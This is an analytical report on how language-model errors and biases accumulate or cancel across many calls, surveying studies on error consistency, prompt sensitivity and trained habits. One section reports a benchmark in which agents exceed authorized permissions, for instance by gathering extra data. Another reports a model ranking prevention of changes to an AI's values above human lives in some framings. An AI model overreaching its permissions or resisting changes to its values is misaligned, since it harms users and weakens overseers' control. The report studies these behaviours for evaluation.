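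The measure also combines failures that have different causes. An agent might lose track of an instruction it read long before, fail to look up something it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision might fix the first failure but not the others. Combining failures can also hide a shared bias, because the same habit can have different results. A coding agent that never reads a file before editing it might break a different test on each run, and the measure would count much of this as variance.

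One of the paper's authors accepted part of the criticism in a comment under RobertM's post. The author proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and distinguished it from two other things people might mean by coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are correlated. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. Hägele and colleagues later revised their blog post to use the term "error incoherence" and to describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

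In a long job, errors can differ between runs even though each run repeats its own mistake from beginning to end. In one run, for example, the model might misread the archive's date format and apply that reading to every letter, and in the next run it might settle on a different misreading. The letters within each run would then share an error, but the weights would not determine which one.

### Errors that survive resampling

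Some errors hardly vary between samples. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to follow instructions. The researchers counted an error as confident if the model gave the tokens of its wrong answer an average probability (geometric mean) of at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the instruction-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many.

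The team then sampled ten new answers, at temperature 0.7, to each question on which an instruction-trained model had made a confident error. In 68.4% of cases, the model gave the same false name all ten times. In a separate test on 4,422 questions with one of Meta's models, voting over ten samples removed only 6.8% of the confident errors. A measure of how well samples agreed in meaning distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well in the base models, with a score of 0.78 where guessing gives 0.5, but it scored only 0.51 in the instruction-trained models.

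The 68.4% covers only errors to which the model had given a high probability, which are the ones most likely to recur. By the paper's counts, these confident errors made up only about 5% to 16% of all errors by the instruction-trained models. The researchers also set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If every token of a false name has a probability above 0.9, this setting removes all the alternatives and the ten samples have to agree.

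Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the weights. To check this, they ran three of the instruction-trained models without the chat template, the standard text that marks where a user's message and the model's reply begin.

| Model | Confident errors, base model | Instruction-trained, with chat template | Instruction-trained, without chat template |
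|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so the template cannot be the whole cause. But removing it eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for LLaMA. Measured by the number of errors rather than by ratios, the context accounts for at least as much of the increase as the weights do on their own.

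The exact ratios in this comparison are also not very reliable. The prompt for the base models contained two solved examples, but the template-free prompt printed in the paper's appendix does not include them. The paper also reports 1,768 confident errors for the instruction-trained Qwen3-8B in its main comparison but 924 here. Still, the large gap between base and instruction-trained models appears in both comparisons.

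Even if all the figures were exact, they would only demonstrate cross-sample consistency, because false names have no obvious direction in common.

### Simulated voters

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) measured both repetition and direction in simulated votes. The researchers gave models the race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics of real respondents to American election surveys, and asked whom each person would vote for. The surveys covered the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, with between 1,978 and 5,141 respondents each. Respondents had reported their votes, so the researchers could compare each one with the simulated vote.

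Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each ran five times per voter at temperature 0.7. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for 99.3% to 99.6% of voters, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The models' preferences can therefore have been close to 55/45 for only a few voters. Even if a model had a 90% chance of choosing one candidate for each voter, all five runs would agree for only about 59% of voters.

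Claude was right about roughly 82% to 85% of the voters, so it repeated many wrong votes as well as correct ones. Its error-incoherence score, using the Brier version, would be about 0.01 or less. Taking a majority vote over the five runs did not detectably change the largest error for any racial group. Averaging the runs instead changed each group's error by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Many of the repeated errors were also in the same direction. Claude's simulated men voted Democratic less often than real men in all three elections, by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points. Its simulated women voted Democratic too often, by 3.3, 8.6 and 3.5 points. Claude therefore made the difference between men and women about three times as large as the real one. Llama also made men too Republican in each election, and both models did the same with voters with at most a high school education. Errors for racial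 groups were less stable from one election to another.

Each voter is a different context, so the results for men and women are evidence that the bias is consistent across contexts. But its direction depended on the gender stated in the profile. When the researchers removed gender from the 2020 profiles, the largest gender error fell by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, with no significant loss of accuracy. When they gave Claude only a voter's gender, it assigned all men to one candidate and all women to the other in each of 20 repetitions. The tendency to exaggerate the difference is in the weights, but the word in the context is needed to activate it.

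The errors for men and women partly cancel in the total. Claude's Democratic share was off by more than 10 points for some large groups, but never by more than 3.1 points overall. A job that simulated only men would accumulate a strong Republican bias, while a job that simulated the whole electorate would show much less.

### Why the findings are compatible

The studies differ in how much randomness they allowed and which outputs they counted, which may explain why errors scatter more and more in one and barely change in the other two.

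| Study | Typical output | What changed between runs | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Long reasoning and an answer, or many actions | The random draw, and in two tests also the solved examples | All errors, weighted by size |
| Huang and colleagues | A short name | The random draw, without the least likely tokens | Errors with a probability of at least 0.95 |
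| Qi and colleagues | A vote, in at most 60 tokens | The random draw | All votes, right or wrong |

Generating a vote or a name takes few random draws, and if the model strongly favours one option, temperature 0.7 seldom changes the result. A long chain of reasoning takes thousands of draws, any of which may change the reasoning that follows. This difference in length could account for most of the disagreement, although no one has tested the same questions both ways with the same models across these studies. The kind of question also matters, because a profile labelled "male" gives the model the same strong cue on every run, whereas a hard science problem may give it no comparable cue.

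When a job is split into small steps, each step is therefore likely to repeat its errors more reliably than one long run would, because short outputs leave less room for randomness within each call. The variance formula does not show this effect. If the errors at different steps lean the same way, the job is closer to the conditions under which a shared bias adds up. Otherwise, it repeats a collection of unrelated mistakes.

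To find out which of these applies, the builder has to keep the sign of each error and average over many contexts. Running each context many times is inefficient. With 10,000 calls, the builder could sample 333 tasks thirty times each and measure the common bias with a standard error of 0.019 hours. One call on each of 10,000 tasks would reduce the standard error to 0.010 hours. The bias of 0.05 hours is 2.6 standard errors from zero in the first case and 4.8 in the second.

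## What rewording the prompt changes

Instead of resampling the same prompt, the builder could keep the tasks fixed and vary their presentation between calls by rewording the instructions, reordering a list of options or swapping the worked examples. Each call then gets a new draw of whatever part of the context effect c comes from presentation. This helps only with biases that depend on presentation.

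### Presentation biases and content biases

Suppose the builder has the model choose between two equally good suppliers, one cheap and one expensive, in 10,000 calls. A model with a presentation bias might pick the option listed first 60% of the time. It gives the expensive supplier about 6,000 contracts if the prompt always lists that supplier first, but about 5,000 if the scaffold shuffles the order. A model with a content bias might pick the expensive supplier 60% of the time wherever it appears, which still gives it about 6,000 contracts if the order is shuffled.

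Shuffling the options stops a presentation bias from pushing every choice in the same direction, but it doesn't eliminate the errors. If one supplier is better, and the model picks it 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, shuffling leaves 30% of the choices wrong. Shuffling also cancels the bias only if an option's position is unrelated to its content. If a scaffold always lists the current plan before the proposed change, a bias toward the first option becomes a bias toward the current plan at every step.

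Hiring decisions are a real example of content bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. In another test it describes, a gender bias barely changed when the researchers modified the content of the résumés. But the direction of such a bias may depend on how the advertisement describes the job, since the paper also describes a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the male-oriented framing of job advertisements in its evaluations.

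Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested how much the order of options affects current models' answers. Six language models answered 1,700 exam questions with the options in eight different orders, and also eight times in the original order. So did two versions of Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to the options it receives instead of writing text. No model's accuracy varied by more than 2.6 points between orders, but that range understates how many individual answers changed. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers and gained 62.

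Much of this was ordinary variation between runs. The share of questions on which a language model changed its choice was only 2 to 7 points higher when the options were shuffled than when the original order was repeated. For Jev it was about 26 points higher. Many errors persisted in every order. When a language model chose the same option all eight times, it was wrong in 18% to 21% of cases, depending on the model. Position can't explain those errors, but the option labels might, because each option kept its label when it moved. A preference for the label "A" would persist through this shuffling and look like a content bias.

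### Sensitivity and scoring

Older studies found that wording had large effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy varied by 76 points when only the formatting changed. Some of this sensitivity may have come from the scoring. A program that accepts only "B" will mark "the second one" as wrong, so a prompt that elicits the longer answer makes the model look less accurate.

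In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six tests using twelve prompt templates. They compared conventional scoring with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so a range of 1.7 is more likely.) On a mathematics test where the scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions, the templates made little difference under either method.

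The average can stay stable even when individual answers change. Human annotators checked 300 questions under all twelve templates, and 27% of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On the hardest science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always took the most likely token, so sampling did not cause these changes, although rounding may have caused a few.

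Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity in *Brittlebench*. Changes to the prompt accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. They ran each version of a question only once, so this figure includes any randomness between runs and is an upper bound on the effect of the prompt changes. The type of change also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points of accuracy to the most harmful word-level changes, such as typos, but only 0.4 points to the most harmful paraphrases. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3 points to word-level changes and 5.7 to paraphrases. None of the six open-weight models lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrases.

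The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Except with GPT-5, paraphrasing rarely changed a model's average score by much, though it did change many individual answers. Typos, by contrast, made every model worse, so mixing them into the prompts at random would add a bias instead of averaging one out. Neither study can show whether the builder's estimates would be too high or too low, because accuracy scores count errors in both directions the same way.

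### Different strategies for different attempts

If one prompt repeatedly leads a model to the same mistake, giving each attempt a different strategy might make the mistakes more varied. Nitarach tested this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem at temperature 1, and a weighted vote picked the answer. He mixed the original prompt with three others, which told the model to try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem before solving it.

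With the original prompt for all eight attempts, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs (standard deviation 1.7). Nitarach ran each mixture once. Two of them scored 40, and the one that divided the attempts equally among the four prompts scored 38. He concludes that more diversity means worse performance, but the mixtures also average 39.3, and one score of 38 is too close to the baseline to establish a difference. A prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41, 38 and 34 on three runs. The results support the weaker conclusion that mixing strategies brought no visible gain.

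Part of the reason may be that the alternative prompts were worse. When Nitarach used each of them for all eight attempts, they scored 37, 39 and 36. Their average was two points below the baseline, or nearly two standard errors.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a large vote settles on the most likely answer, so varying the prompt helps only if it makes the right answer the most likely one. Suppose the original prompt gives the right answer 35% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time. If a second prompt also gives the right answer 35% of the time but that wrong answer only 20%, splitting the calls equally between the prompts gives the right answer 35% of the time and the wrong one 30%, and the vote becomes correct. If the wrong answer is just as common under the second prompt, mixing the prompts doesn't help.

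Variety is more useful when a reliable checker picks the answer instead of a vote, because only one attempt has to be correct. The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by the same model included a correct answer to about 45 or 46 of the problems. That is about six more than the baseline vote solved, though the vote used only eight attempts.

AIMO 3 is one competition with numerical answers, and almost all the prompt experiments used one model, so the failure may not carry over to other tasks. In proof checking, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports the opposite result for two models, including gpt-oss-120b. Twelve different prompts beat the best single prompt repeated twelve times, even though the researchers chose the voting threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing its results. Merging all twelve into one long prompt did no better than an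 ordinary prompt. The twelve prompts had the models check different aspects of a proof, so each could catch errors the others missed, whereas Nitarach's strategies were all ways of finding the same number.

### Votes over identical and varied requests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, compared the two kinds of vote directly. Four models read a contract and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention the matter. For each of 30 contracts, the researchers sent one request twelve times and four versions of the request three times each. The versions kept the statement's wording but varied whether the model saw 16 other statements, whether it had to judge those as well, and whether its answer on the target statement had to come first or last. The researchers then calculated how a majority vote among three answers would have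 performed.

| Model | Identical requests, one answer | Identical requests, vote of three | Varied requests, one answer | Varied requests, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13.0 | 80.6% | 80.2% | 79.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 81.7% | 81.8% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 82.5% | 82.9% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

Voting changed accuracy by −0.40 to +0.41 points with identical requests and by +0.19 to +1.11 points with varied ones. All eight confidence intervals include zero, although the estimates slightly favor varied requests. Each change is relative to a single answer to the same kind of request. For GPT-5.6-Terra, varying the requests lowered the accuracy of single answers, and voting over varied requests did worse than a single answer to the fixed request. On another 93 contracts, voting over varied requests raised accuracy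 by 0.36 points for Gemini and lowered it by between 0.63 and 1.02 points for the other three models.

Voting failed to help partly because many errors were the same in every version. The models gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on 6 to 17 of the 93 contracts, and these contracts accounted for 42% to 74% of all wrong or invalid answers. In 13 of Jev's 17 such cases, the contract did not mention the matter, but Jev reported a contradiction in eight and support in five. The sample is small, but it suggests a content bias towards finding an answer in the contract, which changing the form of the request did not remove.

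Voting over reworded prompts can make labels more consistent without making them more accurate. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), researchers took a vote over the labels produced by up to ten rewordings of a prompt. The agreement score rose to 0.95 and varied much less, but they warn that the labels are not necessarily more correct.

### Splitting error into shares

To find out how much of the error comes from the prompt, researchers can use a crossed design, in which every model receives every prompt for every item. Suppose the builder's model estimates ten hours for plumbing and twenty for roofing under one prompt, and twelve and eighteen under another. The average is fifteen hours with either prompt, so the prompt has no effect of its own. But the combination of prompt and task moves each estimate by one hour from that task's average. Statisticians call this an interaction.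 For one model, the full breakdown is

estimate = overall average + task effect + prompt effect + interaction + noise

and the variance of each term, divided by the total variance, is its share. With more than one model, the breakdown also includes a model effect and the model's interactions with everything else.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) studied 16 language models that rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with students' errors, under several prompting strategies. Hardy and Kim put each rating on a common scale with a statistical estimate of how much the teacher's students had learned that year, and squared the difference between the two. They then split the variation in these squared errors into components.

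| Source of variation | Median share |
|---|---|
| Item (the aspect of teaching) | 0.08 |
| Model | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 0.02 |
| Transcript | 0.02 |
| Model × item × transcript | 0.19 |
| Model × prompt × transcript | 0.14 |
| The eight other interactions together | 0.15 |
| Remainder (all four combined, plus noise) | 0.24 |

The shares are medians of separate estimates, so they don't add up to exactly one. No prompt was consistently much better or worse than the others, but a prompt could matter on a particular transcript with a particular model. The 2% share for prompts is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. Squaring the errors also removed their direction. When Hardy and Kim kept the sign, the share for item and transcript together rose substantially, so ratings tended to err in the same direction on the same aspect of the same lesson, though that direction could differ from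 one lesson to the next.

Messing used a crossed design to study the average score over a whole test. When three models judged the safety of other models' answers, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the average, and the choice of judge for 43.8%. The interaction between prompt and judge accounted for another 12.4%. A job that uses only one model can't separate this interaction from the prompt's own effect, because both stay the same in every call, so the 0.5% understates how much the choice of prompt could shift the job's results. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all effects involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt.

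The share of variance that prompts explain also depends on what researchers measure. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the models' ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many they produced.

Even a prompt that accounts for a small share of the variance can matter in a long job. If a fixed prompt accounts for 2% of the variance of a single estimate and the other 98% is independent from call to call, then after 49 calls the prompt contributes as much to the variance of the total as everything else. A small share for the prompt also does not mean that the rest is a bias in the weights, because the common bias μ is part of the overall average and adds no variance.

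### Rewording and instructions against a known bias

Rewording can average out effects that differ between versions of the prompt, but it leaves the builder's drift of 500 hours from μ unchanged. The versions may also share some effects, especially if one person or one model wrote them all, and rewording cannot average those out.

An instruction such as "your estimates tend to run slightly high, so correct for this" is instead meant to push every call in the same direction, as when OpenAI told a model not to mention goblins. If the instruction lowers the average estimate by 0.04 hours, the drift falls from 500 hours to 100. If it lowers it by 0.2 hours, the total comes out 1,500 hours too low, because an overcorrection repeated in every call adds up just as the original bias did.

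The builder must already know about the bias and its direction to write such an instruction, whereas random rewording can average out wording effects that nobody has noticed. The model may also follow the instruction only in part. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which models still favoured certain options after being explicitly told not to. The builder would therefore have to measure the average error again after adding the instruction, preferably on new tasks.

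## How a trained habit carries over to different tasks and roles

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the task, but the calls in a long job may also differ in topic, kind of work and the role the model plays. A bias can add up across those calls only if it keeps the same direction despite these differences.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains an unusually well-documented habit of this kind, in which the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more. The company found the cause a few months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

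ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities at the time. For one of them, Nerdy, the company used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) telling the model to be a playful mentor who deflates pretension. The company trained this personality with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher for Nerdy style than outputs for the same problem without those words.

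The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was therefore about 27 times the overall average (66.7/2.5), while the rate in all other responses was about a third of the average (33.3/97.5). This means goblins were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it. Some of that gap may come from the users, since people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

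The other third of the mentions doesn't prove that the habit had spread, because people sometimes ask about goblins. OpenAI also tracked the rate of mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the company had applied the reward only with the prompt. This is better evidence about the weights than the usage figures are, because the prompts stayed the same while the weights changed. However, the post doesn't describe a training run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in training may have contributed.

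The same proportional rise can add very different numbers of goblin mentions. Suppose that training tripled both rates, from 1 to 3 mentions per 10,000 responses without the Nerdy prompt and from 78 to 234 with it. That adds 2 mentions per 10,000 responses without the prompt and 156 with it. Averaged over all responses, 2.5% of which use Nerdy, the increase is about 6 per 10,000, but a job that never uses Nerdy gets 2. One possible explanation for the equal proportions is that training raised the model's scores for creature words by a similar amount in both settings. Adding a fixed amount to a token's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor, whatever the odds were before.

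The habit then reinforced itself from one round of training to the next, because the company reuses some of its models' outputs as example answers for later models to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Mentions fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, but it still used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even outside Nerdy, so the habit no longer depended on the prompt that had produced it.

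OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. For Codex, its coding agent, it added a line to the standing instructions to suppress mentions of the creatures, and it published a command that lets users who want them back delete the line. Codex runs on the same weights with or without the line. OpenAI gives no rates for the two versions, so we can't tell how well the line works. But someone who measured the habit only in ordinary Codex sessions could conclude that GPT-5.5 had lost it, when an instruction in every call was suppressing it.

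### Overstepping permissions

A habit of using goblin metaphors is mostly harmless, and its effects do not accumulate. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied a habit whose effects can. They looked for agents that exceed what the user has authorized without anyone trying to trick them. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra material, although the contact record it already has is enough. They call this authorization drift, but this report calls it "overreach" to avoid confusion with the accumulated bias Nμ.

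Their benchmark has 648 tasks in seven areas, such as cloud administration, finance and personal planning. Each task is meant to have a permitted way to complete it and several tempting shortcuts that exceed the agent's permissions. A program counts a run as overreach if any action matches one on a list of unauthorized actions. The researchers tested 13 models, with four runs per task.

| Models | Share of runs with overreach | Share of runs that completed the task |
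|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 92% |
| Five Qwen models | 43% to 61% | 90% to 93% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39% | 71% |
| Three Mistral models | 24% to 32% | 81% to 83% |
| Three Llama models | 3% to 17% | 27% to 63% |

Each model's overall rate of overreach was very stable, with a standard deviation below 0.02 between runs of the benchmark. But the rate could be this stable even if different tasks went wrong in each run. If a model had an independent 55% chance of overreach on each of 648 tasks, its overall rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 648), which is also just under 0.02.

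How often overreach recurs on the same task is more informative. If every task had the same 55% chance of overreach in each run, about 96% of tasks would show it at least once in four runs, and those tasks would show it in about 57% of their runs. On tasks where they overreached at least once, the three models with the highest rates did so in 83% to 86% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached at least once on only 66% of the tasks. If the chance of overreach varies between tasks according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between two runs of the same task, so four runs count as only about 1.2 independent runs.

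The lapses occur across many different tasks, which is evidence of a common direction and not only of consistency across samples. Averaged over all models, the lapse rate ranged from 32% in data and research tasks to 50% in productivity and workspace tasks. For almost every model, the most common lapse was collecting more data than the task needed. The tendency may be fairly mild at each opportunity. Most tasks contain six opportunities for overreach, and if these were independent, a 13% chance at each would produce at least one lapse in 57% of runs.

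However, the benchmark counts only overreach. An agent can also be too cautious and ignore records it is allowed to use, but this never lowers its overreach score. A model that erred equally often in both directions would still have a positive score, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate a signed average like μ.

The team's method of choosing tasks also raises the rates. They had two probe models make eight trial runs of each task, and accepted it automatically only if at least two of those runs contained overreach. They revised tasks that failed this or a second check, and sent about half of all tasks to human reviewers after three rounds. One of the probes, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest overreach rate of all 13 models. Cao and colleagues therefore present the benchmark as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents overreach in ordinary use. The average overreach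 rate would be lower in a job with fewer temptations.

The tasks seldom forced the models to overreach. On 86% of the tasks that the team analysed, at least one run by one of eight models succeeded without overreach. Putting Qwen3.6-35B-A3B into a scaffold that separates planning from execution cut its overreach rate from 61% to 8%. Much of this improvement may have come from the model doing less, because the share of its compliant runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. The same scaffold raised the overreach rate of the small Llama-3.1-8B from 12% to 21%.

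### Habits of working

Goblins and overreach are habits people had already noticed. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, using 345,667 published records of agents at work. They sampled 27,803 of these, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 scaffolds, and computed 318 features of behaviour, such as how often an agent plans or uses words that express certainty. They then subtracted the average effect of each kind of task and each scaffold.

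To count as a trait of the model, a feature had to pass three tests. It had to be stable between random halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task. Models that scored high on it in one kind of task had to be more likely to score high on it in others. At least a tenth of the remaining variance had to lie between models rather than between runs of the same model. Only 79 of the 318 features passed all three.

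The thresholds were fairly low. The second test, for example, required an average correlation of only 0.3 between tasks. But even a weak trait can matter in a long job. Suppose a tenth of a feature's variance lies between models and the rest lies between runs of the same model. The crossover formula then gives 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a typical model's accumulated deviation from the average model matches the random scatter after only nine independent runs.

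This supports the idea that weights carry general habits, but it compares models with each other rather than with a target, so it misses any habit they all share. Subtracting a scaffold's average effect also doesn't remove interactions, such as when the same scaffold makes one model plan more and another plan less.

A narrower study found that some agents are much less consistent from task to task than others. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) analysed 9,191 attempts by six older coding agents to fix software problems. They trained a program to predict success from twelve features, such as the number of steps and the share of steps spent editing files. For each attempt, they recorded how much each feature contributed to the prediction, as a vector of twelve numbers. They measured an agent's consistency as the average cosine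 similarity between its vectors.

| Agent | Average cosine, attempts at the same task | Average cosine, all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Three Llama agents | 0.31 to 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

The Llama agents were somewhat consistent when repeating a task but had almost no common approach across tasks. We can't attribute this to their weights, because all three ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent. The measure is also somewhat fragile. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the features directly instead of their contributions to the prediction, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap between the Claude and Llama agents disappeared. Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also looks more consistent across all attempts than across attempts at the same task. The same-task figure comes from only 60 tasks, which may not be typical.

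If the steps in a long job had an average cosine of 0.07 between them, they would add up to about 26% of the total they would reach if they all pointed the same way. But the arrows in this study describe what predicts success, and two attempts with similar arrows may have quite different effects on the software.

Some working habits are also hard to change on purpose. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) examines open-weight models using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by pushing the activations along its direction. Nine traits that are useful in agents, including resourcefulness and goal-orientation, behaved like defaults and left little room for steering. These traits may be deeply trained, but there would also be little room for steering if the models already scored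 near the top of the scale.

### Values in different kinds of work

Researchers mostly tested models' values with different questions before they tested them in different kinds of work. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024) describes a study with 8,000 questions on 300 topics. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4, were fairly consistent across paraphrases, related questions and translations, but less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia.

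In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task. They had five models choose between two outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money, while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In a fifth condition, the prompt named no task. The models also compared countries on questions like which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy.

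The broad order of the outcomes was nearly the same across jobs, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two jobs, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two jobs. The models' implied exchange rates, meaning how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest.

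In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a human death. When writing a school essay, it did so for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

In tests of Llama-3.3-70B, changing the job significantly altered the model's choices between countries in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30 and changing the temperature in 8 of 150. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 1.5 significant results for paraphrasing and 7.5 for temperature, so neither effect clearly exceeds chance. A bias can therefore persist when a prompt is reworded but change when the model does a different kind of work.

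The preferences that held up in every job were mostly strong and obvious ones, like preferring a saved life to a sum of money, while finer preferences changed from job to job. This complicates the claim about fixed weights, which is mainly about mild biases. The finer preferences may still have a common direction on average over many jobs, but one job is not enough to find it.

Some prompts shifted all five models in the same direction, relative to their own averages. Asking for a video script shifted them towards favouring countries in the Global South, so a thousand calls that all write video scripts would share a lean that comes partly from the genre. Naming no job in the prompt shifted them towards the Global North, so a prompt with no stated job isn't a neutral baseline.

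Irrelevant context can also change a bias. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose pronouns for people in short texts. In isolated sentences, the choices correlated with gender stereotypes. When the researchers added a little context that should have made no difference, those correlations weakened or disappeared, and the best predictor of the model's choice became the gender of a pronoun that referred to someone else. Depending on the model, simple repetition of that pronoun could not explain the dependence on context in 19% to 52% of cases. A stereotype that shows up clearly in a test with isolated sentences may therefore have much less effect in a job that processes whole documents.

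### Assigned roles and self-descriptions

Developers often tell a model who it is, which can make its behaviour more consistent. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of traits associated with ADHD and answered a questionnaire in that role. Differences between conversations with the same model and instructions accounted for only about 7% of the variance in scores. The share is small partly because the researchers assigned very different personas, which increases the total variance. But scores also varied less with the high-intensity persona (standard deviation 2.59) than with no persona (4.45), so in this case the instruction supplied much of the consistency.

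*PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that models' personality scores changed with the locations and events in the prompt, often in the same direction as people's but by much more. The shifts were especially large in agent systems such as AutoGen.

Questionnaire scores may not predict much about what a model does at work, though. Zhao and colleagues compared the traits they found in agents' behaviour with the models' descriptions of their own personalities. A behavioural factor they call "energetic" correlated at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion, its closest counterpart. None of the correlations with self-reports was significant after correction for the number of tests. A persona might therefore change a model's questionnaire answers without changing its work much, and the work might vary even when the answers are stable.

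An instruction's effects may also persist after it is removed. In a small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini began with a self-description that emphasized careful reasoning and uncertainty. The researcher replaced it with one that emphasized quick, decisive answers, and the system built up a memory of its interactions. After the researcher restored the original description, the answers remained more decisive than they had been at the start. The weights never changed, and the description was the same at the beginning and end, so the stored memory is the likely source.

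### A research agent and its rules

Instructions can push the steps of a job in the same direction even when they never mention a direction. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one model work for about ten weeks on improving the design of an image-recognition program. The model proposed roughly a hundred changes, one at a time, and tested each by retraining the program.

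After every experiment, the agent kept the change if the result beat the best design so far and reverted it otherwise. It also had to read a log of its earlier experiments at the start of each session. In the first two phases, the program's accuracy on a standard set of small images rose by about 27 percentage points.

The agent's proposals became cautious and repetitive. It always built on the current best design instead of returning to an abandoned one. Late in the project, it found a small improvement, then proposed five variations on it, all of which failed. During this stretch, it repeatedly wrote in its log that it should switch to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small change.

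The keep-or-revert rule could produce this record even if the weights contain no preference for small steps. The rule is a form of hill climbing, which accepts only changes that improve the current design. The agent therefore can't develop two designs side by side, or accept a temporary loss to reach a better design later. Even an agent that proposed changes at random would build on the current best design every time, because the rule reverts everything else.

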